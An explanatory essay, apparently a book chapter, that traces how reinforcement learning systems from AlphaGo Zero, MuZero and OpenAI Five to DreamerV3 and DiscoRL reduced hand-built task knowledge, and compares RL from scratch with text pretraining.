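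Search also made a large difference during play. Silver and colleagues measured strength in Elo points, a scale on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. With five seconds per move, the fully trained AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185. Its network alone, always playing the move to which it assigned the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Its rating was still close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015, which searched using 176 graphics processors. The network had evidently learned much of what search finds during training, so the gap of 2,130 points understates search's contribution.

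### What DeepMind removed

AlphaGo started from thousands of human games (DeepMind, 2017), and its networks received hand-made features of the position as input. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, and its input was only the stones on the board in the current position and the last few. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol.

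To test how much human games helped, Silver and colleagues trained the same network to imitate human players. It predicted 54% of professionals' moves, against 49% for the self-taught network. Human examples were a useful head start in Go, but the self-taught program didn't need them and was beating the human-trained one within a day.

Some of the improvement came from ideas that weren't specific to Go. Replacing AlphaGo's network with a residual network, a design from image recognition, added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

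AlphaGo Zero still used some knowledge of Go. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change how good a position is for a player, so the program turned each training position into eight. The developers also tuned the search settings for Go, and again for a larger network.

AlphaZero removed these too. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied it to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The symmetries of Go don't hold in chess, because pawns move only forwards, and AlphaZero did not use them in any of the three games. It also used the same hyperparameters for all three, except for the random noise mixed into the priors at the start of each search to make self-play more varied. The noise parameter was 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, decreasing as the typical number of legal moves grew.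 A low value concentrates the noise on a few moves.

Several other pieces of knowledge stayed:

- the rules, which the search used to work out where each move led and to score finished games
- a grid-shaped input for each game, with extra entries for matters such as castling and repeated positions
- a coding of the possible moves based on how the pieces move
- a maximum game length based on the typical length

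AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against the chess program Stockfish and eight of 100 against the shogi program Elmo. At Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. The symmetries may still have been useful, because AlphaZero had trained on 21 million games of Go, over four times as many as that version, and the extra computation may have made up for not using them.

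Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced MuZero, which no longer used the rules of the game inside its search. AlphaZero needed the rules to find the position after a move, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of a game. MuZero uses a learned model for all three. One part of its network turns the observed board into a list of numbers, and another predicts how those numbers change after a move. Training only requires the numbers to support good predictions of rewards, values and moves, not to describe the board. MuZero still receives the list of legal moves for the actual position, and the real game still enforces the rules when MuZero moves.

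In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength. The same approach also worked on 57 Atari games, where its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's. The previous best program scored 1,921% after nearly twice as much experience.

| Help from people | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hand-made features | Yes | No | No | No |
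| Symmetries of Go | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Search settings tuned for one game | Yes | Yes | Only the noise | Shared by board games, changed for Atari |
| Rules inside the search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only legal moves at the start |

Some of MuZero's changes did not reduce the designers' work. In chess it needed the last 100 positions as input, where AlphaZero had used eight, because otherwise it couldn't predict certain draws. For Atari, the developers cut the simulations from 800 to 50 and introduced a discount factor of 0.997. But they also replaced some manual work with a general rule. PUCT adds a value to an exploration term, so the values need a known scale, and Atari scores differ enormously between games. MuZero rescales values by the lowest and highest found so far in the current search, so the developers didn't need to look up the highest possible score for each game.

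### Tuning the search

Search adds its own hyperparameters, such as the constant c in the PUCT formula, which controls how much the search explores. AlphaGo's developers also had to choose how much weight to give rollouts relative to the value network, and how to divide the program's thinking time. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind tuned these settings.

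The team first tried changing one setting at a time. They played 1,000 games for each value, at about 20 minutes per game, so testing one value took 6.7 hours even on 400 graphics processors. Six settings with five values each would have taken more than eight days. They switched to Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to estimate the win rate of untested settings and the uncertainty of each estimate. It next tests the setting with the greatest expected improvement. Each test needed only 50 games. A win rate from 50 games has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, but the model also uses results from similar settings.

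Before the match with Lee Sedol, two rounds of tuning AlphaGo's search raised its win rate against the untuned version from 50% to 63.2% and 64.4%, or about 100 Elo points each time. With a tuned schedule for thinking time, AlphaGo won 66.5% of games against a version that used a fixed 30 seconds per move. Tuning produced larger gains, between 129 and 300 Elo points, for the fast versions of AlphaGo that generated training games, because their best settings were very different from those for normal play.

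Good values for AlphaGo's settings often depended on each other. Chen and colleagues found combinations that nobody could have reached by adjusting one setting at a time, or in some cases even two. Eimer and colleagues, by contrast, found few such interactions on the pendulum and Acrobot. The best values also changed when DeepMind moved AlphaGo to new hardware, so the team had to tune it again.

Tuning eventually simplified the program. As the value network improved, the optimiser gave less and less weight to rollouts, and the team dropped them.

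### Dota 2: long games without search

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's later system for the game, beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the system.

Dota 2 is poorly suited to AlphaGo's search. Each player sees only part of the map. A match lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions, and at each one OpenAI Five chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions. Two successive actions by one player span only a quarter of a second but allow at least 64 million sequences, compared with about 62,500 for two successive moves in Go. OpenAI instead used PPO and self-play, without tree search.

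Because matches are so long, the team wrote a shaped reward with about 20 terms, based on their own knowledge of the game. A win added 5 points, a death subtracted 1, and each unit of gold added 0.006. Killing an enemy subtracted 0.6, because the gold and experience from a kill already added so much. Players become more powerful during a match and collect more of everything, so the team also cut all rewards by 40% every ten minutes, except the one for winning. After 45 minutes, the reduced rewards counted a tenth as much as at the start.

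To get the five players to work as a team, the developers also had to adjust how rewards were shared. They began with mostly individual rewards and increased the shared portion during training. Fully shared rewards are noisy because each player's reward depends heavily on what the others do, but players who share nothing have no reason to help each other.

The agent could learn without the shaped reward, though much more slowly. In a small experiment that rewarded only the result of the match, it still consistently beat a hand-written program. That is far below champion level, so the experiment doesn't show that the sparse reward would have been enough to reach it. Berner and colleagues also found a sign that the shaped reward didn't quite measure winning. When they set 128 of the network's parameters to zero, the modified agent won about 55% of its games against the original. Training had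 probably missed this improvement because the change barely affected the shaped reward.

The team also simplified the game. OpenAI Five could play 17 of the 117 characters, and neither side could use items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules controlled item purchases and the order in which characters learned their abilities. The restriction on characters may have been mostly a convenience, since training with 80 of them slowed early learning by only about 20%.

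The developers also added a rule by hand because the agents kept moving around as a group of five. It assigned them to different parts of the map and penalised them for leaving. A later test found that the rule had little benefit.

### Rebuilding an agent during training

OpenAI Five trained for ten months, while the game's publisher released new versions and the developers kept changing the agent's inputs, actions and network. Restarting training after each change would have cost too much, so the developers found a way to keep training the same agent, which they called surgery. For example, they added an input by connecting it to the network with weights of zero. The agent then behaved exactly as before, and could gradually learn to use the new input as training continued. They performed surgery more than twenty times.

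Surgery worked better for some changes than for others. When the team let the network, rather than a script, decide when to pay for a fallen character's immediate return, the network at first made worse decisions than the script had, and the rest of its strategy began adapting to them. The team solved this by introducing the new action in a small share of games and slowly raising that share.

People also adjusted the hyperparameters during the run, because separate experiments at full scale were too expensive. In the days before an important tournament in August 2018, they changed the learning rate repeatedly, and their system then lost both matches. Berner and colleagues concluded that human intuition, especially under time pressure, is not the best way to choose such settings.

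After the victory, the team trained a new agent from scratch with the final design. The table compares this run, called Rerun, with the original. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 10 months | 2 months |
| Computation for updating the network | 770 petaflop/s-days | 150 petaflop/s-days |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five |

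Rerun reached a higher level than the first run with a fifth of the computation, but nobody could have started with it, because its design came out of that run. The difference in computation is a rough measure of how much extra was needed to develop the training environment and the agent while training was already under way. It omits the many smaller experiments and the computation used to run the games and choose actions in them, which was about twice that used to update the network.

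### StarCraft II: imitation and a league

StarCraft II, in which players build an economy and command an army, also hides information and requires thousands of actions per game. DeepMind's AlphaStar had to choose among about 10²⁶ actions at each step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how two other properties of the game shaped the system.

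In StarCraft II, new strategies are very hard to discover by chance. An agent that fights well with ground troops will do worse if it builds a few aircraft and uses them badly. It would have to carry out a long series of steps correctly before aircraft helped it win. AlphaStar therefore began by imitating human games. During RL, it also received a penalty for straying too far from the policy it had learned by imitation, and in some games a reward for following a strategy that a human had used.

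Imitation alone placed AlphaStar above 84% of ranked human players. DeepMind (2019) reported that an early version trained this way beat the game's built-in "Elite" program in 95% of games. Vinyals and colleagues tested what human data contributed in a simplified setting, with one map and one pairing of StarCraft's three races, using ratings that start from 0 for a player that does nothing.

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
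|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no RL | 936 |
| RL starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent was weaker than the "Very Easy" built-in program, rated 418. In Go, though, RL from scratch had overtaken imitation within a day. The rules of Go force a result however badly both sides play, so even random games contain wins to learn from, and search then improves on every move.

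StarCraft's other difficult property is that strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that starts with rock and trains only against its latest copy will learn paper, then scissors, then rock again, beating its predecessor each time without getting better overall. Vinyals and colleagues found that agents trained by plain self-play scored nearly as high as agents trained against a mixture of current and past opponents, but forgot more of how to beat earlier versions of themselves. Their lowest win rate against an earlier version averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for agents trained on the mixture.

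The full system trained a league of twelve agents. Three main agents, one for each race, played against each other and all earlier versions, with more games against the opponents that beat them most often. Three other agents trained only to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and six looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. In the simplified setting, adding these specialist opponents raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824. After 44 days of training on 32 of Google's AI chips per agent, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players.

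OpenAI Five faced a similar risk of cycles and dealt with it more simply, by playing 20% of its games against older versions of itself. Nobody tested the league on Dota 2, so it is unclear whether StarCraft needed a more elaborate method or the two teams just chose differently.

### What search requires

A search like AlphaGo Zero's helps only if the program can predict the position a move leads to, limit itself to a manageable number of moves, and judge unfinished positions accurately.

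A program needs accurate estimates of its winning chances to pick the better move reliably. Suppose one move gives a 60% chance of winning and another 50%. If the estimates are typically off by 5 percentage points, the program picks the better move 92% of the time. If they are off by 30 points, it does so only 59% of the time. Averaging over many positions helps when the errors are independent, but not when the network misjudges all the positions after a move in the same way.

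MuZero benefited much more from extra search in Go than on Atari. In Go, it kept getting stronger with up to a hundred times more search time than in training. On Atari, more search brought only small gains, which stopped at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected that the learned model was less accurate on Atari. They also pointed out that their method did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

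### Why search carried over poorly to free text

Writing text fully meets one of these conditions, because the result of adding a word is entirely predictable. The number of possibilities is a greater problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 1,000 tokens, compared with about 10³⁶⁰ sequences of moves in Go. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because a language model gives nearly all of those answers a negligible probability, much as AlphaGo's network rules out most moves.

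*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a failed attempt by the Chinese company DeepSeek to use this kind of search in developing its reasoning model. The researchers had the model divide its answers into reasoning steps, searched over those steps using a value model, and trained both models on the answers they found. To keep the search manageable, they limited how many continuations it could try from each point, but the model then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a value model that could judge individual steps. Without one, repeated search and training did not keep improving the model as it had AlphaGo. DeepSeek instead succeeded with RL that scored complete answers.

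The value estimate was probably the more basic problem. In Go, a position contains everything that matters for the rest of the game, apart from a few rules about repetition, and millions of finished games show how such positions turn out. A half-written solution is harder to judge, because it may contain an unnoticed error or look confused just before the decisive idea. DeepSeek's report is still limited evidence, since it describes one team's attempt without detailed measurements. The team failed to improve the model itself repeatedly through search, but the report says that search could improve a finished model's answers if a good value model was available.

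### Why it worked better for formal proof

A computer program checks every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a language model with a search modelled on AlphaZero's. The model proposes a step, and Lean either rejects it or returns what remains to be proved. The search therefore has exact positions to work from, as in a board game, and Lean rejects a wrong proof however persuasive it is.

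AlphaProof's search still needed adapting. In a game, a player needs just one good move, but a step in a proof can split a problem into several parts that must all be proved. AlphaProof's search tree therefore distinguishes between alternative steps, of which only one has to work, and parts that all need proof.

The developers also had to find enough problems to train on. A Go program can play endless games from one starting position, but a program that proves theorems needs someone to state each one. The developers used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into some 80 million formal statements. Some translations were inaccurate, but they were still precise statements that the program could try to prove or disprove.

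At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days. For the hardest problems, the system generated many variations of each one and trained on them before solving the original. This was extra RL for a single task, but nobody designed that training by hand.

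### How general the machinery became

The machinery became more general from AlphaGo to MuZero. Within about four years, DeepMind went from a Go program that relied on human games to a method that could also learn chess, shogi and 57 Atari games. Programs often got better, or at least no worse, when developers removed knowledge of a particular game, which is the strongest argument against the view that RL must inherently be tailored to each task. Some of the hand-built machinery had been a substitute for better networks or more computation.

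But the developers had to build a specialised version that worked before they could see what to remove. DeepMind dropped rollouts after finding, through tuning, that a good value network made them unnecessary, and OpenAI learned how to train Rerun by spending ten months on OpenAI Five. The simplified method also covered a limited range of tasks. Teams that moved to games with hidden information and enormous numbers of actions could reuse general algorithms such as PPO, but they still added shaped rewards, scripts, surgery and a league.

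Both teams expected their methods to apply more widely. DeepMind (2019) wrote that AlphaStar's techniques could be useful in many other domains. Berner and colleagues thought theirs could solve any continuous contest between two teams if a computer could simulate it in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. Few tasks outside games meet those conditions. A robot can't play millions of matches against itself in the real world, and an office task has no opponent whose skill rises with the agent's.

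A general method could still produce skills that were limited to one game. Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, using thousands of chips to generate the self-play games. The shogi network started from random weights, so it gained nothing from the training of the chess network that beat Stockfish.

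## Attempts to use one configuration for every task

AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi with almost identical settings, but those games all end in a win, a loss or a draw, so its rewards were always on the same scale. Video games and robot tasks vary much more. Several teams have tried to build an algorithm that learns such varied tasks with one configuration, and others have tried to automate the tuning.

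### The hand work behind DQN

In 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues reported in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* that DQN had learned to play 49 Atari games. They trained a separate network on each game but used the same network design, learning algorithm and hyperparameters for all of them. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the games. On 29, it closed more than 75% of the gap between the scores of random play and a professional games tester.

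One configuration was enough for DQN partly because its developers had made the games more alike. During training they clipped rewards to between −1 and 1, which made it easier to use one learning rate but also changed the task. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but the agent received a reward of 1 for either. Ms. Pac-Man was one of DQN's weakest games, though clipping may not have been the reason.

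The team chose the hyperparameters through an informal search on five of the games, because a systematic search would have taken too much computation. DQN passed the 75% mark on four of those five and on 25 of the other 44, so the settings evidently carried over to Atari games that nobody had tuned them for. Five games are too few to tell whether tuning gave them an advantage, and DQN did badly on Seaquest, one of the five.

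Other choices suited Atari games in general. The program combined pairs of successive frames, because some objects flicker on the old hardware, and it repeated each action for four frames. Few of these choices make sense for a robot. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) compared the published settings of Rainbow, DQN's successor, with those of TD3, a common algorithm for simulated robots.

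| Setting | Rainbow (Atari) | TD3 (simulated robots) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0000625 | 0.001 |
| Batch size | 32 | 100 |
| Steps between updates of the target network | 8,000 | about 200 |
| Random steps at the start | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Discount γ | 0.99 | 0.99 |

### How DreamerV3 learns

In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) set out to use one configuration for both kinds of task and several others. Their algorithm, DreamerV3, trains three networks at once: a world model that predicts what will happen, a critic that estimates values, and an actor that chooses actions.

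The world model compresses each observation into a short code. It uses the codes so far and the agent's actions to predict the next code, the reward and whether the attempt will continue. It also has to reconstruct the observation from the code, so it learns from every image or sensor reading, even those without a reward.

The actor and critic learn entirely inside this model. Starting from a situation in the agent's stored experience, the world model predicts the next 16 steps while the actor picks the actions. The critic estimates the return beyond those steps, and the actor learns from the result with a policy gradient. In the real environment, the actor chooses actions without a search like MuZero's.

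Most of DreamerV3's new parts deal with quantities whose size varies between tasks. One is the amount of detail in the images. A world model's codes must be informative enough to reconstruct the observation but simple enough to predict. Earlier versions of Dreamer needed a different balance between the two for a detailed 3D scene than for a simple game where single pixels matter. DreamerV3 gives simplicity a small fixed weight and ignores it once the codes are predictable to within about 1.44 bits, so that training can focus on the details.

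### Shrinking large numbers

Another problem is the size of the numbers that the networks have to predict. DreamerV3 compresses them with a function called symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

Symlog turns a reward of 1 into ln 2, or 0.69, and a reward of 10,000 into ln 10,001, or 9.21. This makes the second reward about 13 times as large as the first, instead of 10,000 times. If a network starts out predicting zero and trains on the squared error, symlog reduces the ratio between the two rewards' gradients by the same amount. Unlike DQN's clipping, symlog keeps the two rewards distinct, and the program can undo it exactly. It also works for negative numbers and hardly changes numbers near zero.

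DreamerV3 applies symlog directly to numeric observations, such as joint angles. For rewards and values, its network assigns probabilities to a set of bins instead of outputting a number directly. The bins are evenly spaced on the symlog scale from −20 to 20, which covers rewards between about −485 million and 485 million. The prediction is the average of the bins' values, weighted by their probabilities.

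Suppose the bins were one symlog unit apart. A reward of 10,000 would fall between the bins for 8,102 and 22,025. The training target would be 86% on the lower bin and 14% on the upper one, because the bin values weighted by these probabilities average to 10,000. A reward of 1 would fall between the bins for 0 and 1.72, with targets of 42% and 58%. In both cases the network is trained only to match two probabilities, so the size of the gradient no longer depends on the size of the reward. The loss has the same form as the loss for predicting the next token of a text.

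This also helps when returns vary by chance. If an action leads to a return of 0 half the time and 10,000 the other half, the critic can assign probability to both outcomes, although the actor uses only the average.

### Keeping exploration in proportion

The entropy bonus has to be in proportion to the rewards. DreamerV3 fixes its weight at 0.0003 for every task and rescales the advantages instead:

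scaled advantage = (return − value estimate) / max(1, S)

S is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, smoothed over time. If returns range from 0 to 10,000 in one game and from 0 to 10 in another, an action better by 5% of the range has a scaled advantage of 0.05 in both. Using percentiles keeps rare, extreme returns from distorting the scale. If one attempt in a hundred earned 1,000 and the rest earned between 0 and 10, dividing by the full range would make ordinary differences a hundred times too small.

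The floor of 1 matters when the agent has not found any rewards yet. Its estimated returns then differ only because of small errors in the networks, perhaps by 0.001. If such errors make the estimates for two actions differ by 0.0001, the best policy under the entropy bonus picks the apparently better action 58% of the time with the floor, so the agent keeps trying both. Without the floor, the program would divide by 0.001 and turn the difference into 0.1. The agent would then pick that action practically every time and stop exploring because of an error. Hafner and colleagues tried several other ways of balancing exploration but found no settings for them that were stable across all their tasks.

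### More than 150 tasks

DreamerV3 was tested on more than 150 tasks from eight areas, including Atari games, simulated robots, 3D mazes and Minecraft. It outscored PPO in every area, even though PPO had been tuned to find its best single configuration. On the 57 Atari games, it outscored MuZero while using a fraction of the computation. A specialised algorithm, EfficientZero, scored higher when agents had only two hours of experience per Atari game. The comparison is uneven because EfficientZero uses tree search, changes its hyperparameters during training and restarted levels early.

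PPO is still useful despite its low scores. It ran about ten times faster than DreamerV3 at a typical setting, so where a fast simulator makes experience easy to collect, PPO can partly make up for learning less from each step.

One hyperparameter, the replay ratio, did vary with how much experience each benchmark allowed. It is the number of stored steps that the agent trains on for every new step. Higher ratios improved performance in the two environments where the team tested this, but required more computation. Choosing the ratio is therefore mostly a matter of how much computation to use, unlike choosing a learning rate, which can be too high as well as too low. Increasing the model size from 12 million to 400 million parameters also raised scores and reduced the experience needed, with no change to the learning rate or batch size.

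The developers could see results on most of these benchmarks while choosing their techniques, so the benchmarks are an imperfect test of how DreamerV3 would do on a new task. Minecraft is a better test, because training on it takes so long that extensive tuning would have been difficult.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

To get a diamond, a Minecraft player must first obtain a series of other items, such as wood, a stone pickaxe and an iron pickaxe. This takes experienced people about 20 minutes. Each attempt is in a new random world and lasts up to 36,000 steps, or half an hour. Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 ten times with its default settings, and every run found diamonds within 100 million steps. None of the other algorithms they ran found any, including two they had tuned for Minecraft. Each DreamerV3 run took nine days on one graphics processor. An earlier OpenAI system, VPT, had found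 diamonds after learning from recordings of human players and then training for nine days on 720 processors, but it played with more realistic and difficult controls.

DreamerV3 found diamonds in every run, but not in every attempt. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) describes it as solving the task only occasionally and suggests that its memory may be too short for such long tasks.

People had also prepared the task. The organisers of an earlier competition had chosen 12 milestones on the way to the diamond, and the agent earned 1 point for each. These rewards, which Hafner and colleagues call sparse, were also written by hand and given for partial progress. The agent could craft an item with a single action and received a list of the milestones it had already reached.

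The team also made blocks break faster, because in the ordinary game a player may have to hold down the mouse button for 400 steps to break one. An agent that picks at random among 25 actions would hold it down that long about once in 10⁵⁶⁰ tries, so no choice of learning rate would have helped. The team also fixed bugs, including one that ended the attempt when the agent broke the diamond ore, often before it could pick up the diamond and collect the reward. DreamerV3's algorithm needed no tuning for this task, but people still had to change the game so that an agent could learn the task.

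### Where the robustness comes from

When Hafner and colleagues removed DreamerV3's techniques one at a time on 14 tasks, average performance fell each time. Each technique was critical on some tasks and made little difference on others, which would be expected if each protects against one particular way a task can be unusual.

DreamerV3's techniques may not work as well in other algorithms. Adkins and colleagues tested several of its normalisations in PPO, including percentile scaling with and without the floor. None both improved PPO's tuned score and made it less sensitive to its hyperparameters. That may be because their five robot tasks were so similar, but the result also fits DreamerV3's own tests, in which performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct observations. PPO has no world model, and its networks learn only from rewards and value estimates.

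Fujimoto and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why predicting the environment should help. If the value function is a weighted sum of learned features, its error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times a combination of the errors in predicting the next reward and the next features. Features that predict the environment well therefore support good value estimates, although at a discount factor γ of 0.99 the multiplier is 100, so small prediction errors can still allow large errors in value. The environment's responses are also steadier training targets than value estimates, because they stay the same while the policy changes.

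Their algorithm, MR.Q, uses this idea without simulating future attempts. One network turns the observation and action into features, and trains by predicting the reward, the next features and whether the attempt will end. The policy and value function then learn from these features by ordinary model-free methods. Only the first part of the network has to change between images and joint angles, because everything after it receives a list of numbers of the same length. Fujimoto and colleagues tested MR.Q with one set of hyperparameters on 118 environments from four benchmarks. They describe the results as competitive with specialised algorithms, a more modest claim than Hafner and colleagues make. But MR.Q trains much faster than general algorithms that rely on a world model.

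*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) used one configuration for 104 tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot's joints. Like its predecessor, TD-MPC, it plans a few steps ahead with a learned model, sampling many short sequences of actions and then sampling again around the best ones. Unlike TD-MPC, it needs no special settings for controlling a simulated dog.

Research teams have reached different conclusions about whether TD-MPC2 or DreamerV3 is more robust. Hansen and colleagues found that DreamerV3 was prone to numerical failures on the dog tasks and needed much more experience than TD-MPC2 on a humanoid, though they could only test the version available in 2023. Hafner and colleagues later found that the two performed about equally on 20 control tasks when the agents received joint positions and speeds, but that DreamerV3 did better when they received images. They also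 found that TD-MPC2's code modifies images in ways that its paper does not mention and that are crucial to its results, so even an algorithm with a fixed configuration can depend on choices that appear only in the code.

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds planning to MR.Q and again uses one configuration for all its benchmarks. It takes nearly all the planning settings from TD-MPC2, so hyperparameters can sometimes carry over from one algorithm to another. *Flying on Imagination* (2026) applies DreamerV3 to a simulated four-rotor drone. The researchers first searched over four settings, including the size of the world model and the length of its training sequences, rather than relying on the defaults. The chosen configuration then worked in their other drone environments without retuning, at least as judged by how accurately the world model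 predicted what the drone would see. Tuning once for a family of similar tasks may be a more realistic goal than never tuning.

### One configuration, many separate agents

DreamerV3 uses the same configuration across tasks, but it has to train a new agent from random weights for each one. The agent that finds diamonds in Minecraft, for example, has learned nothing about Atari. AlphaZero and DQN also had to train a new agent for each game. Someone also has to provide a simulator and a reward for each task.

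Hansen and colleagues also trained a single network with 317 million parameters to perform 80 control tasks, using recorded behaviour of varying quality. The network receives a learned code that identifies the task. The program pads every robot's observations and actions to the same length, so a robot with few joints leaves some outputs unused. Larger versions performed better, whereas enlarging the original TD-MPC had often made it worse. The agent still needed rewards for every task in its training data.

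### Automating the search

Instead of using one configuration for every task, a team can have a program find a good one for each. Population-based training does this while the agents are learning. A team might start 20 agents with different random settings and compare their performance at regular intervals. The program then copies the network weights and settings of the best few agents to the worst few, and multiplies each copied setting by, say, 0.8 or 1.2 before training continues.

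Bad settings therefore do not waste an entire run, and the settings can change as the agent improves. A high entropy bonus may be useful early on and harmful later, which a search for a single fixed value would miss. But the method selects for short-term improvement. Lowering the learning rate often gives a quick improvement because it reduces noise, even if it slows learning in the long run. Small changes also limit how far the search can move. If each increase multiplies the learning rate by 1.2, it takes 13 increases in a row to make it ten times larger. The team also has to train 20 agents to get one.

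The settings in such a search can include the weights in the reward. According to Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, a 2019 system by Jaderberg and colleagues gave early evidence that tuning the hyperparameters and the reward together can work better than tuning only the hyperparameters under a hand-designed reward. That evidence came from a single environment, so Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues tested the idea on four tasks: landing a spacecraft, making a four-legged robot run, making a humanoid run, and wiping a table with a robot arm.

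They first mapped how hyperparameters and reward weights interact on the landing task. For each pair of one hyperparameter and one reward weight, they tried 100 values of each with ten seeds per combination, or 100,000 training runs per pair. The best value of one often depended on the other, as in the corridor example, though the strength of the effect varied.

They then used DEHB, the tool that had done best in Eimer and colleagues' comparison, to search over four hyperparameters for PPO or seven for SAC, together with three to seven reward weights. They scored each policy by a separate measure of the real goal, such as the amount of dirt wiped off. With the same amount of computation, searching over everything at once did at least about as well as tuning only the hyperparameters or only the reward, and clearly better on the humanoid and the wiping task. Fixing half of the settings at poor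 values evidently hurts results more than enlarging the search space does. Penalising inconsistent results during the search produced policies that were much more consistent and about as good on average.

People still had to write the terms of each reward, and the search only adjusted the terms' weights, whereas Eureka has a language model write the terms as well. Each search also used as much computation as 133 full training runs for PPO, or 80 for SAC. The search for the wiping task took about 120 hours. At DreamerV3's nine days per run, 133 runs of Minecraft would take more than three years on one graphics processor. Automated search saves people's time, but when training runs take this long, a configuration that works without a search is far more useful.

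### Learning the algorithm itself

All of these methods adjust the settings of an algorithm that people designed. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) called it an open question whether a program could discover alternatives to basic ideas such as value functions. A DeepMind team that included several of the same people later answered that question on a much larger scale with DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*).

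PPO trains its networks to reduce a loss defined by a hand-written formula. In DiscoRL, a separate neural network called the meta-network computes the loss from the agent's predictions and rewards. Each agent outputs a policy and some additional predictions with no assigned meaning. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its loss doesn't help the agents learn anything useful. Hundreds of agents train with it in parallel, each in its own environment. The system then calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' performance, adjusts the meta-network to improve that performance, and repeats the process.

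The unassigned predictions came to encode information that designers had not specified, such as whether a large reward was coming and how random the policy would soon be. A value function combines all future rewards into one number, so these predictions gave the agents more to learn from.

The team trained the first version of the rule, Disco57, on the 57 standard Atari games. They then used it unchanged to train new agents on ProcGen's generated games and on 30 tasks in 3D worlds. They added those two collections to the training environments to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on three further games: Crafter, NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban. Across these benchmarks, the learned rules matched or beat the best human-designed algorithms. The results on unfamiliar games matter more, because a rule trained on Atari could have become specialised to Atari.

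It is less clear whether DiscoRL's method is the best way to learn an algorithm. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had hardly compared the different approaches. DiscoRL's meta-network also replaces only the loss formula. People still choose the agent's network, and each new agent still learns its task from scratch.

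DiscoRL improved as the team increased the number, variety and complexity of its environments, so the supply of environments is a limit on further progress. Most of those it used were games, for which people had already built a simulator and a score.

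## Why pretraining on text was easier to scale

DiscoRL's learning rule improved as its developers added environments, but somebody had to build each environment first. Teams that pretrain language models started with a huge supply of text that people had already written for other purposes. The table compares pretraining with RL as researchers practised it before combining the two.

| | Pretraining on text | RL from scratch |
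|---|---|---|
| Objective | Predict the next token, whatever the subject | A separate reward for each task |
| Source of data | Existing text | A simulator that somebody has to build |
| After a bad update | The next batch of text is unchanged | The agent collects worse data |
| Result | One model for many tasks | Usually one agent per game or robot |
| Small trial runs | Predict the loss of much larger runs | May succeed or fail by chance |

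### One training run, many uses

Pretraining gives a model skills that its developers never planned for. Toby Ord pointed out in an October 2025 article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that models even learn about fashion advice and Ming dynasty politics, so better results on one subject usually came with better results on others. DeepMind had hoped that its Atari agent could also use what it learned in one game to learn another, but training on one game usually made the next one harder to learn.

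As a result, text pretraining gave companies more general programs for the computation they used than RL did. OpenAI used 770 petaflop/s-days to update OpenAI Five's network, not counting the computation for playing the games, and got a program that could play a restricted version of Dota 2. In 2020 it reported using about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, less than five times as much, to pretrain GPT-3, which could translate, answer questions and write simple code after seeing a few examples in its prompt. OpenAI Five also used a lot of computation for its time. According to the GPT-3 paper, Google's T5-11B, one of the largest language models of 2019, took about 380 petaflop/s-days to pretrain, roughly half as much as OpenAI Five, and it could be used for a much wider range of tasks.

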